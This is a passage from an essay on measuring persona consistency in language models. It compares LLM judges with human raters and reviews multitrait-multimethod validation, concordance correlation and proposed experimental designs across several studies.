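To compare judges, Li and colleagues built test sets from existing dialogues whose replies had been written to show a high or low level of one Big Five trait. In the easy set, the judge sees the same reply with two profiles, the correct one and its opposite. For example, a reply full of creative plans appears once with a high-openness profile and once with a low-openness one. In the hard set, the judge sees the correct pair of reply and profile alongside two similar but incorrect pairs. An incorrect pair may have the same reply with the profile of a different trait, or a reply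 written for a different trait.

Their main measure is strict accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct pair scores higher than every wrong one. GPT-5.4, rating from 1 to 5, achieved 97.0% on the easy set and 44.6% on the hard set.

Part of this drop comes from how strict accuracy is calculated. Random guessing without ties would score 50% on the easy set but only 33% on the hard one, because the right pair must outscore two wrong ones. Ties also count as failures, and they are common when a judge has only five possible scores. Llama-3.1 scored 3.9% on the hard set when it rated in whole numbers, far below random guessing, because it gave so many equal scores.

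A second measure looks at one correct and one wrong pair at a time and gives half credit for a tie:

| Judge | Easy set, strict | Easy set, pairwise | Hard set, strict | Hard set, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, rating from 1 to 5 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 44.6% | 78.9% |
| Selene Mini | 74.4% | 82.8% | 23.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5, rating from 1 to 5 | 77.8% | 85.9% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 97.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% | 80.9% |

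The two easy-set figures for GPT-5.4 imply that it never preferred the opposite profile and the remaining 3% were ties. Selene Mini, the judge that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, preferred the opposite profile about 9% of the time and tied on another 17%. Selene Mini might do better with their more detailed rubrics, but these results are still a good reason to validate a small judge carefully.

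PRISM produces decimal scores, so it rarely ties. On the hard set, it beats GPT-5.4 by almost 24 percentage points on strict accuracy but by only two on the pairwise measure. Bringing an older open model up to GPT-5.4's level is a good result, but much less dramatic than it looks from the strict scores.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from having three dimensions. With Qwen2.5 on the hard set, each dimension alone scored between 0.77 and 0.79 on the pairwise measure, compared with 0.81 for all three and 0.72 for the ordinary rating. Most of the gain therefore appeared with a single concrete question scored by probability. Asking one question about overall consistency, scored the same way, would show whether the split matters.

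Giving a reply three separate scores can also show where it went wrong. Li and colleagues asked three people to label 450 replies on each dimension and compared their majority labels with PRISM's scores, this time using Llama-3.1. People had also marked PRISM's lowest-scoring dimension as contradicting the persona in 75.3% of cases on the easy set and 63.3% on the hard set. These scores are useful for finding problems but not accurate enough to settle an individual case.

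### Whether the hard replies are really out of character

The Big Five traits are separate, so one reply can easily show two of them. When the accountant writes "No. It's a holiday", she is being both reserved and blunt. The hard set, however, relies on the assumption that a reply written to show one trait is wrong for a persona with another.

In one published example, the profile describes a highly agreeable person, and a friend has just congratulated her on finishing her book. The intended reply warmly thanks the friend for being so kind and selfless. The reply labelled wrong, which was written for an extravert, also thanks the friend and offers to take him out to dinner. This is also agreeable, so a judge that gave both replies a 5 would be following the rubric correctly, but the result would count as a failure under strict accuracy.

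The other near miss in the same example pairs the warm reply with a profile of high neuroticism, meaning the character is prone to stress and worry. Nothing in the reply suggests worry, but an anxious person could also thank a friend this way. A fair score would probably be 3, for uncertain.

Human ratings suggest that this objection is only partly right. Three graduate students rated a sample of 50 groups from the hard set. They gave the intended pairs an average of 4.21 and the near misses 2.24, so they found most of the near misses out of character. They scored 90.5% on the pairwise measure, compared with GPT-5.4's 78.9% on a larger sample, so GPT-5.4 seems to miss differences that people can see.

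Yet the students rated the intended pair above both alternatives in only 75.0% of the groups, a measure called strict accuracy. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.57. Alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works for more than two raters and treats near misses as smaller disagreements. On the easy set, the students' strict accuracy was 98.0% and their alpha was 0.69.

GPT-5.4's 44.6% is therefore better compared with 75% than with a perfect score. Even that comparison is rough, because with 50 groups the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The students also specialized in language technology, so they may have been quicker than ordinary readers to notice which trait each reply was written to show.

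### Length and fluency

Li and colleagues warn that judges overrate replies that are fluent and helpful but out of character. Their Big Five test sets don't measure this very directly. In the easy set, both pairs contain the same reply, so fluency can't differ between them. In the hard set, the competing replies were written for the same scenario and are similarly polished.

Their third test set, which is more relevant here, uses fictional characters, with one right reply and several wrong ones. When a user tells the wooden puppet Pinocchio about seeing a deer and some birds, one of the wrong replies is a composed reflection on the serenity of watching wildlife. It is well written but sounds nothing like an innocent puppet. GPT-5.4 scored 92.5% on the pairwise measure, and people scored 96.9% on a smaller sample. A strong judge seems fairly good at rejecting polished replies that are out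 of character when the character's voice is distinctive.

Length may be a bigger problem, especially for a persona such as the accountant, whose short replies are part of her character. Contreras compared ratings of 25 models with the average word count of their replies. The LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.96), compared with 0.44 (0.08 to 0.73) for the human ratings. Verbosity here means unrequested extras such as disclaimers, so the LLM judges may have been judging it by length, which would be consistent with earlier findings that they favour longer answers.

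The true difference between judges and people is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and Spearman's correction for that noise raises their correlation with word count from 0.44 to about 0.79. That estimate is very uncertain, but people may also have relied heavily on length, with the noise partly hiding it. Disclaimers correlated almost equally with the two sets of ratings, at 0.48 for judges and 0.41 for people, which also suggests a smaller difference.

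### When judges agree with the model's own account

More worryingly, an LLM judge and the model it rates may share the same idea of good behaviour. In Contreras's study, models' self-reports of responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them) correlated at 0.53 (0.32 to 0.72) with LLM judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) with human ratings. An evaluator who used only LLM judges would have concluded that the questionnaire predicted behaviour quite well.

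Noise in the human ratings explains little of this gap, because correcting for it raises the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.26. The surface features that Contreras could measure also explain little of it. After controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks, self-reports had a correlation of 0.67 with the judges' ratings and 0.30 with people's ratings, and the second correlation was not statistically significant.

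Still, this evidence comes from 25 models and only one of five factors. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.042, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Responsiveness also had the largest gap, and choosing which factor to test after looking at all five would make a significant result by chance more likely.

Contreras also checked whether a single shared quality could explain all the scores. If it could, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations. Self-reports and judges correlated at 0.53, and judges and people at 0.59, so the minimum would be about 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. The observed correlation was lower, at 0.18, but the uncertainty is large enough that a single shared quality remains possible, so Contreras calls the pattern suggestive rather than established.

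Even if this result is due to chance, adding more LLM judges can't reveal a bias that they all share with the model being tested. Only people, or a measure that doesn't depend on a language model's ratings, can reveal it.

### What a correct score means when people disagree

All these comparisons use human ratings as the standard, but people often disagree about personas. Contreras measured agreement on individual replies with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give each reply similar scores and near 0 when their disagreements are much larger than the differences between replies. It was 0.43 for guardedness and 0.42 for verbosity, but only 0.25 for boldness, 0.20 for deference and 0.18 for responsiveness. The nine people who rated GPT-2's answers for Tiwari reached 0.996, perhaps because such a weak model makes obvious mistakes.

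Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or fatigue. In those cases there is a correct score, and the average of enough raters will come close to it. But some of it may come from different readings of the same words. Suppose five people rate "No. It's a holiday" for agreeableness. Three find it rude and give it 1, while two find it refreshingly direct and give it 4. A judge that gives it 2 will look accurate because the average is 2.2, even though none of the five people chose 2.

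When raters disagree because they interpret an answer differently, adding more raters will not resolve the disagreement, but it will give a better estimate of how readers are divided. That division is more useful than the average score to a company that wants to know how many customers an accountant persona will offend. Evaluators can distinguish this kind of disagreement from carelessness by asking the same people to score the answers again a week later. Careless raters will often change their scores, while people with a settled interpretation will mostly repeat them.

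Disagreement among people also affects how to grade the judge. Even a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings may be as good as one person's agreement with the rest. To check, an evaluator can leave out one human rater at a time and test whether that person or the judge comes closer to the average of the others. A judge that does as well as the typical rater is a reasonable substitute for one rater, even if it often misses the average.

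In Contreras's study, the models' average human ratings were more reliable than the ratings of individual replies for four of the five factors. Free-form tests therefore provide stronger evidence for differences between models, such as one being more guarded than another, than for a claim that a particular reply was out of character.

Perfect accuracy isn't always a sensible target for a judge. On Li and colleagues' hard set, attentive human readers failed to rank the intended reply first about a quarter of the time. A judge that scored 100% there would have learned which trait each reply was written to show, instead of judging the persona as readers see it.

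## How the two formats can be combined

Multiple-choice options can leave out what a persona would do, and a judge can misread a free-form answer. If an accountant persona comes across as blunt in both formats, neither weakness is likely to explain the result. Evaluators can therefore learn more by testing the same personas both ways, as long as they check what kind of agreement they have found.

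### The multitrait-multimethod test

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score reflects a method as well as a trait. In one example they mention, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality, probably because the raters' general impression of each teacher influenced both.

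To separate the two influences, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. One trait measured in two ways should agree more than two traits measured in one way. Here are some invented correlations for 50 characters, each tested for extraversion and agreeableness with scenario choices and with judged free text:

| | Extraversion, choices | Agreeableness, choices | Extraversion, text |
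|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, choices | 0.40 | | |
| Extraversion, text | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Agreeableness, text | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The two formats correlate at 0.60 on extraversion and 0.55 on agreeableness, both clearly above zero. These correlations should also exceed those between different traits, both in different formats (0.20 and 0.15) and in the same format (0.40 and 0.35). The correlations in this table meet both requirements, though the second is harder to meet because a shared method tends to raise the correlations between traits. With three or more traits, evaluators can also check whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern in each format.

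Now suppose the judge gives any friendly reply high marks for both traits, so that its two sets of scores correlate at 0.75 instead of 0.35. The correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 may stay the same, and an evaluator who tested only extraversion would not notice the problem. But the judge's extraversion scores would correlate more strongly with its agreeableness scores than with the multiple-choice answers about extraversion, so they may mostly measure friendliness.

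Real tests often fail in this way. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a milder failure. Its scenario-choice test correlated at 0.53 on average with the matching parts of a personality questionnaire, but its compliance score correlated at only 0.36 with the questionnaire's compliance score, less than with the questionnaire's scores for gregariousness and openness to ideas.

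The test relies on raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error, as Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. This is a weakness for free text, where a trait may fail the comparison only because a judge's scores are noisy. Marsh and colleagues instead estimate the correlations with the error removed and test the differences formally, which requires several separate items for each trait and method.

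The methods also need to differ enough, because Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as closer to reliability than to validity. Serapio-García and colleagues applied their approach to language models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), but both of their methods were questionnaires. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters and chose among three ways of handling emotion at work, then rated all three from 1 to 5 in a second version. In both versions, more conscientious characters favoured genuine expression less. This is good evidence that the forced choice did not create the pattern, but it doesn't show how the characters would write.

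### One self-report and two tests of behaviour

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) combined a questionnaire, scenario choices and free text to evaluate user simulators, which are language models that play the user in a conversation with an assistant. A developer may build a simulator's persona from one short chat with an anonymous user. Nobody knows that user's real personality, so the researchers compared each persona's behaviour with its own self-report.

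They measured six narrower traits, called facets, from a Big Five questionnaire: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. All three tests scored each facet from 1 to 5.

| Test | Items per facet | What the model does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 3 | Rates statements about itself | Fixed key, median of five runs |
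| Scenario choice | 5 | Picks a course of action | Preset score for each option |
| Free text | 3 | Writes about its concrete behaviour | LLM judge, average of three scores |

Four open-weight models played 75 well-known personas (40 fictional and 35 real) and 200 anonymous users from two collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS. The researchers also varied how they described each persona. For an anonymous user, the model might receive the raw conversation or a profile that GPT-5.5 had written from it.

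The table shows how closely behaviour matched self-report across personas, averaged over the six facets. The last column gives the share of multitrait-multimethod comparisons that met the first three of Campbell and Fiske's requirements.

| Personas | Self-report and choices | Self-report and free text | Met all three requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.80 | 0.71 | 68% |
| WildChat users | 0.79 | 0.67 | 75% |
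| LMSYS users | 0.69 | 0.59 | 63% |

These correlations are high, especially for free text. The pass rates are also better than they may look, because with six facets, each same-facet correlation is compared with 20 others. If the facets were interchangeable and a correlation had to exceed all 20, it would pass only about 5% of the time.

Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every comparison in all three groups, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst. The weak results may not be entirely due to flaws in the tests, because those two facets both belong to openness and should be related. Volatility, unlike respectfulness, may have had an advantage, since it is the only one of the six facets on which a low score is flattering. If a model treated some characters as good at everything and others as bad, volatility would correlate negatively with the other facets.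 It would then pass the comparisons easily unless they ignored the sign of the correlations.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each persona's behaviour could be matched to its own self-report. They state that behaviour fits a persona's own self-report better than any other persona's. But among the 75 well-known personas, the closest self-report was the right one only 15% of the time for choices and 10% for free text, compared with 1.3% by chance. The test is hard because many characters probably have similar profiles, but six facet scores clearly aren't enough to identify an individual.

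They also correlated the six scores within each persona, instead of comparing personas on one facet. The averages for well-known personas ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the description. If most characters are more respectful than volatile, even two unrelated characters' profiles will correlate quite well. The facet-by-facet figures are therefore better evidence that a persona keeps its own traits.

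### Why choices matched self-report more closely

Choices agreed with self-report more closely than free text did for every facet in every group. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to noise in the LLM judge, but their design allows at least two other explanations.

The simplest is the number of items. There were five scenarios per facet but only three writing prompts, and a longer test is more reliable:

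reliability of k items = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

ρ is the reliability of a single item. If ρ is 0.5 for a writing prompt, going from three prompts to five would raise the reliability from 0.75 to 0.83, and a correlation of 0.71 would rise to about 0.75. If ρ is 0.3, the correlation would rise to about 0.78. The difference in test length could therefore account for between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap for well-known personas, even if the judge is not at fault.

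Using two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, changed the correlations by only about 0.02 on average. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one judge, but it is little evidence about noise, because two equally noisy judges would give the same correlation. Averaging the scores of all three judges would be a better test of noise, because if their errors are independent, the average should match self-report more closely than any one judge does.

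The other explanation is that the two constrained formats share a response style. In both, the model is given a set of graded answers and can pick the level that its persona description implies. A model playing the accountant can recognise a question about respect and choose a low option in both formats. In free text it has to write something disrespectful, which is harder for a model trained to be polite. The multitrait-multimethod test is better at detecting a style that moves all the facets together, so it may miss this one, in which the model picks the right level for each facet separately.

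The existing correlations are too few to show whether the same trait lies behind all three test scores. For well-known personas, the correlation averaged 0.73 across the three pairs of tests, which implies that choices and free text correlated at about 0.66. These figures are consistent with a single trait and free text as the noisiest score, but three correlations can nearly always be made to fit that explanation.

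A better test would remove the options from the same 30 scenarios, have the model write what it would do, and measure how reliable the scores are. If noise causes the gap, correcting for unreliability should close it. If the written answers still match self-report less well than the choices do after that correction, a shared response style becomes the better explanation.

### Correlation is not agreement

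A high correlation means that two sets of scores rise and fall together, even if they are far apart. Suppose the accountant scores 2 for respectfulness, 3 for assertiveness and 4 for productiveness on her self-report, and the judge scores her writing 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The correlation is 1 because both sets of scores rise in equal steps, even though she describes herself as blunt and writes fairly politely.

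The concordance correlation coefficient also takes the distance between the scores into account. Lin introduced it in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989):

ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The coefficient is 1 only if the two scores in every pair are identical. For the accountant, the covariance is 0.333, the variances are 0.667 and 0.167, and the averages are 3 and 4, so the coefficient is 0.667 / 1.833, or about 0.36. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the difference in averages. If the judge's scores were all one point lower, the coefficient would be 0.80, and the remaining shortfall would come from their narrower spread.

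Zhang and colleagues report both correlation and concordance. The concordance between self-report and choices was 0.75 for well-known personas, 0.72 for WildChat users and 0.61 for LMSYS users. The concordance between self-report and free text was lower, at 0.59, 0.49 and 0.42 respectively. Respectfulness had the highest correlation of any facet in the free text of WildChat users (0.79), but its concordance was 0.43. An evaluator could use those free-text scores to rank personas by respectfulness, but a persona that rates itself 2 won't necessarily score 2 on its free text.

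The choice of statistic can also change which persona description looks best. For the free text of LMSYS users, the rankings of the four kinds of description by correlation and by concordance were unrelated, although written profiles beat the raw conversation on both. Correlation is enough for choosing the most extraverted of several personas, but concordance is more useful when a developer needs a persona to have a particular level of a trait.

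### Checking against other people's ratings

All three tests can agree with each other and still be wrong about the character. For the well-known personas, Zhang and colleagues could check the results against the Personality Database, a website where users vote on the personalities of characters and public figures. Self-reports correlated with these ratings at 0.62, choices at 0.57 and free text at 0.52.

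Those averages include prompts that stated the character's traits outright, which makes the check partly circular. Self-reports matched the community ratings at 0.95 with such prompts, but at about 0.30 when the model had only the character's words or a description based on them, with the name removed. The ratings are also rough, because users vote on the Big Five rather than on facets. The researchers therefore had to compare assertiveness with a score for extraversion as a whole, which may be why assertiveness matched worst.

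Personas built from little information were often consistent without being accurate. When GLM-5.1 was given raw quotations, a persona's behaviour correlated at 0.75 with its own self-report but at 0.52 with the community ratings. The model may have portrayed a coherent character that differed from the one readers know.

Consistency was still some guide to accuracy. The five kinds of description ranked in the same order by agreement with self-report as by agreement with the community, with stated traits first and raw quotations last. The link was much weaker for individual personas. Zhang and colleagues left out the two kinds of prompt that named the character and used a different format for each kind of agreement, so that a quirk of one format couldn't affect both. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30). A developer could reasonably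 use self-consistency to choose between ways of building personas, but not to certify a particular persona as accurate.

Multiple-choice answers correlated better with the community ratings, but free-text scores were closer to them for all four models, with average errors of 0.78 to 0.88 points compared with 0.87 to 0.98 for multiple choice. Free text may not have been more accurate, though, because scores that stay near the middle of a scale are rarely far from any rating.

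### Why Contreras found almost no agreement

Contreras found an average correlation of 0.09 between self-report and human ratings of free text, whereas Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 with an LLM judge. The type of judge explains little of this difference, because Contreras's self-reports correlated with LLM judges' ratings at 0.13 on average.

More importantly, Zhang and colleagues assigned detailed personas, whereas Contreras tested default ones. A persona description is a common source of both the self-report and the behaviour, and it also makes the personas differ more. Suppose two tests measure the same trait with equal random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tests will correlate at 0.80 if the trait itself has a standard deviation of 1 across fictional characters, but at about 0.26 if it has a standard deviation of 0.3 across AI assistants.

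However, random error isn't the full explanation, because four of the five correlations stayed low after Contreras corrected for it. The remaining difference may come from what each study compared. Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations across personas played by the same model, then averaged them over models. If a model overstates every character's caution by one point, the order of the characters doesn't change.

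Contreras compared different models, so bias in each model's self-ratings could change their ranking. For example, on a five-point scale of caution, model A's behaviour might deserve a 3 and model B's a 3.5. If A's self-rating is one point too high and B's is half a point too low, the self-ratings will be 4 and 3, which reverses the order. Such errors repeat from run to run, so a correction for random noise doesn't remove them.

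The two studies also used the word "behaviour" differently. Zhang and colleagues asked personas to recount concrete behaviour, which is closer to self-description than to action. The accountant, for example, might tell a story about contradicting a colleague in a meeting. Contreras gave the models ordinary requests and had people rate the replies. A model could easily tell a story about being blunt and then answer a client politely.

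Kocielnik and colleagues also assigned personas, but found that the personas' stated intentions barely predicted whether they gave in to a user in a separate conversation. Detailed personas may therefore produce high agreement mainly when the behavioural test is about something the description covers, or involves the persona talking about itself.

The persona descriptions probably explain much of the difference, because agreement rose from 0.74 with raw quotations to 0.92 with stated traits. But no published comparison separates the effect of the descriptions from the effect of the prompts. Researchers could separate them by giving Zhang and colleagues' characters the everyday requests that Contreras used. If self-reports still predicted the replies, the assigned personas would explain most of the difference. If the correlations fell towards zero, the earlier agreement would have depended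 on asking the characters to describe their own behaviour.

### Crossing subject and format

An experiment that separates the effect of the subject from that of the format needs four tests. For the accountant's bluntness, they might look like this:

| | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Rate "I soften bad news" from 1 to 5 | "How do you give people bad news?" |
| Action | A client asks to deduct a holiday; pick one of five replies, from curt to kind | The same client asks; write the reply |

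The main experiments cover only some of these cells. Contreras, for example, compared the top-left test with the bottom-right one. Zhang and colleagues came closest to covering all four, but their writing prompts fall between self-description and action.

The tests should use the same facets, the same situations and the same number of items. Each should take place in a separate conversation. People should score a sample of the free text, and researchers should repeat every test to measure its reliability. They could then correct the correlations for noise and look for these patterns:

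| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four scores agree | The persona is steady, and a cheap test can rank characters well |
| Scores agree within each subject but not between subjects | The model acts differently from how it describes itself |
| Scores agree within each format but not between formats | The format affects the answers more than the subject does |
| Only free-form action disagrees with the rest | The persona shows when the model describes itself or picks an option, but not when it writes a reply |
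| No scores agree | The persona varies from one kind of test to another, or the tests measure different things |

A fourth score also lets researchers detect a shared response style. If one trait lies behind all four scores and their errors are independent, multiplying the two correlations between tests in the same format should give the same result as multiplying the two between tests that differ in both format and subject. For example, same-format correlations of 0.77 (multiple-choice) and 0.60 (free-form) have a product of about 0.46, as do mixed correlations of 0.68 and 0.68. If the two multiple-choice tests share a style, their correlation will be higher than 0.77 and the products will no longer match. A style shared by the two free-form tests would also make the products differ, so researchers would have to check which correlation is too high.

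Average scores matter too, because all four tests could rank the characters identically even if free text made every character seem kinder. If free text raises kindness scores equally for self-description and action, the format or its scoring is probably responsible. If it raises them only for action, the model is probably softening its replies to clients. Zhang and colleagues note that their framework accepts any format that gives one score per facet, so evaluators could add the reply probabilities that Song and colleagues calculated, or score the free text with PRISM's narrower questions.

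The experiment should include default personas from many models as well as assigned characters, since the two may give different results. It also needs many characters. With 75 characters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from 0.56 to 0.80, which is too wide to show most of the differences in question. With 200, it runs from 0.62 to 0.76.
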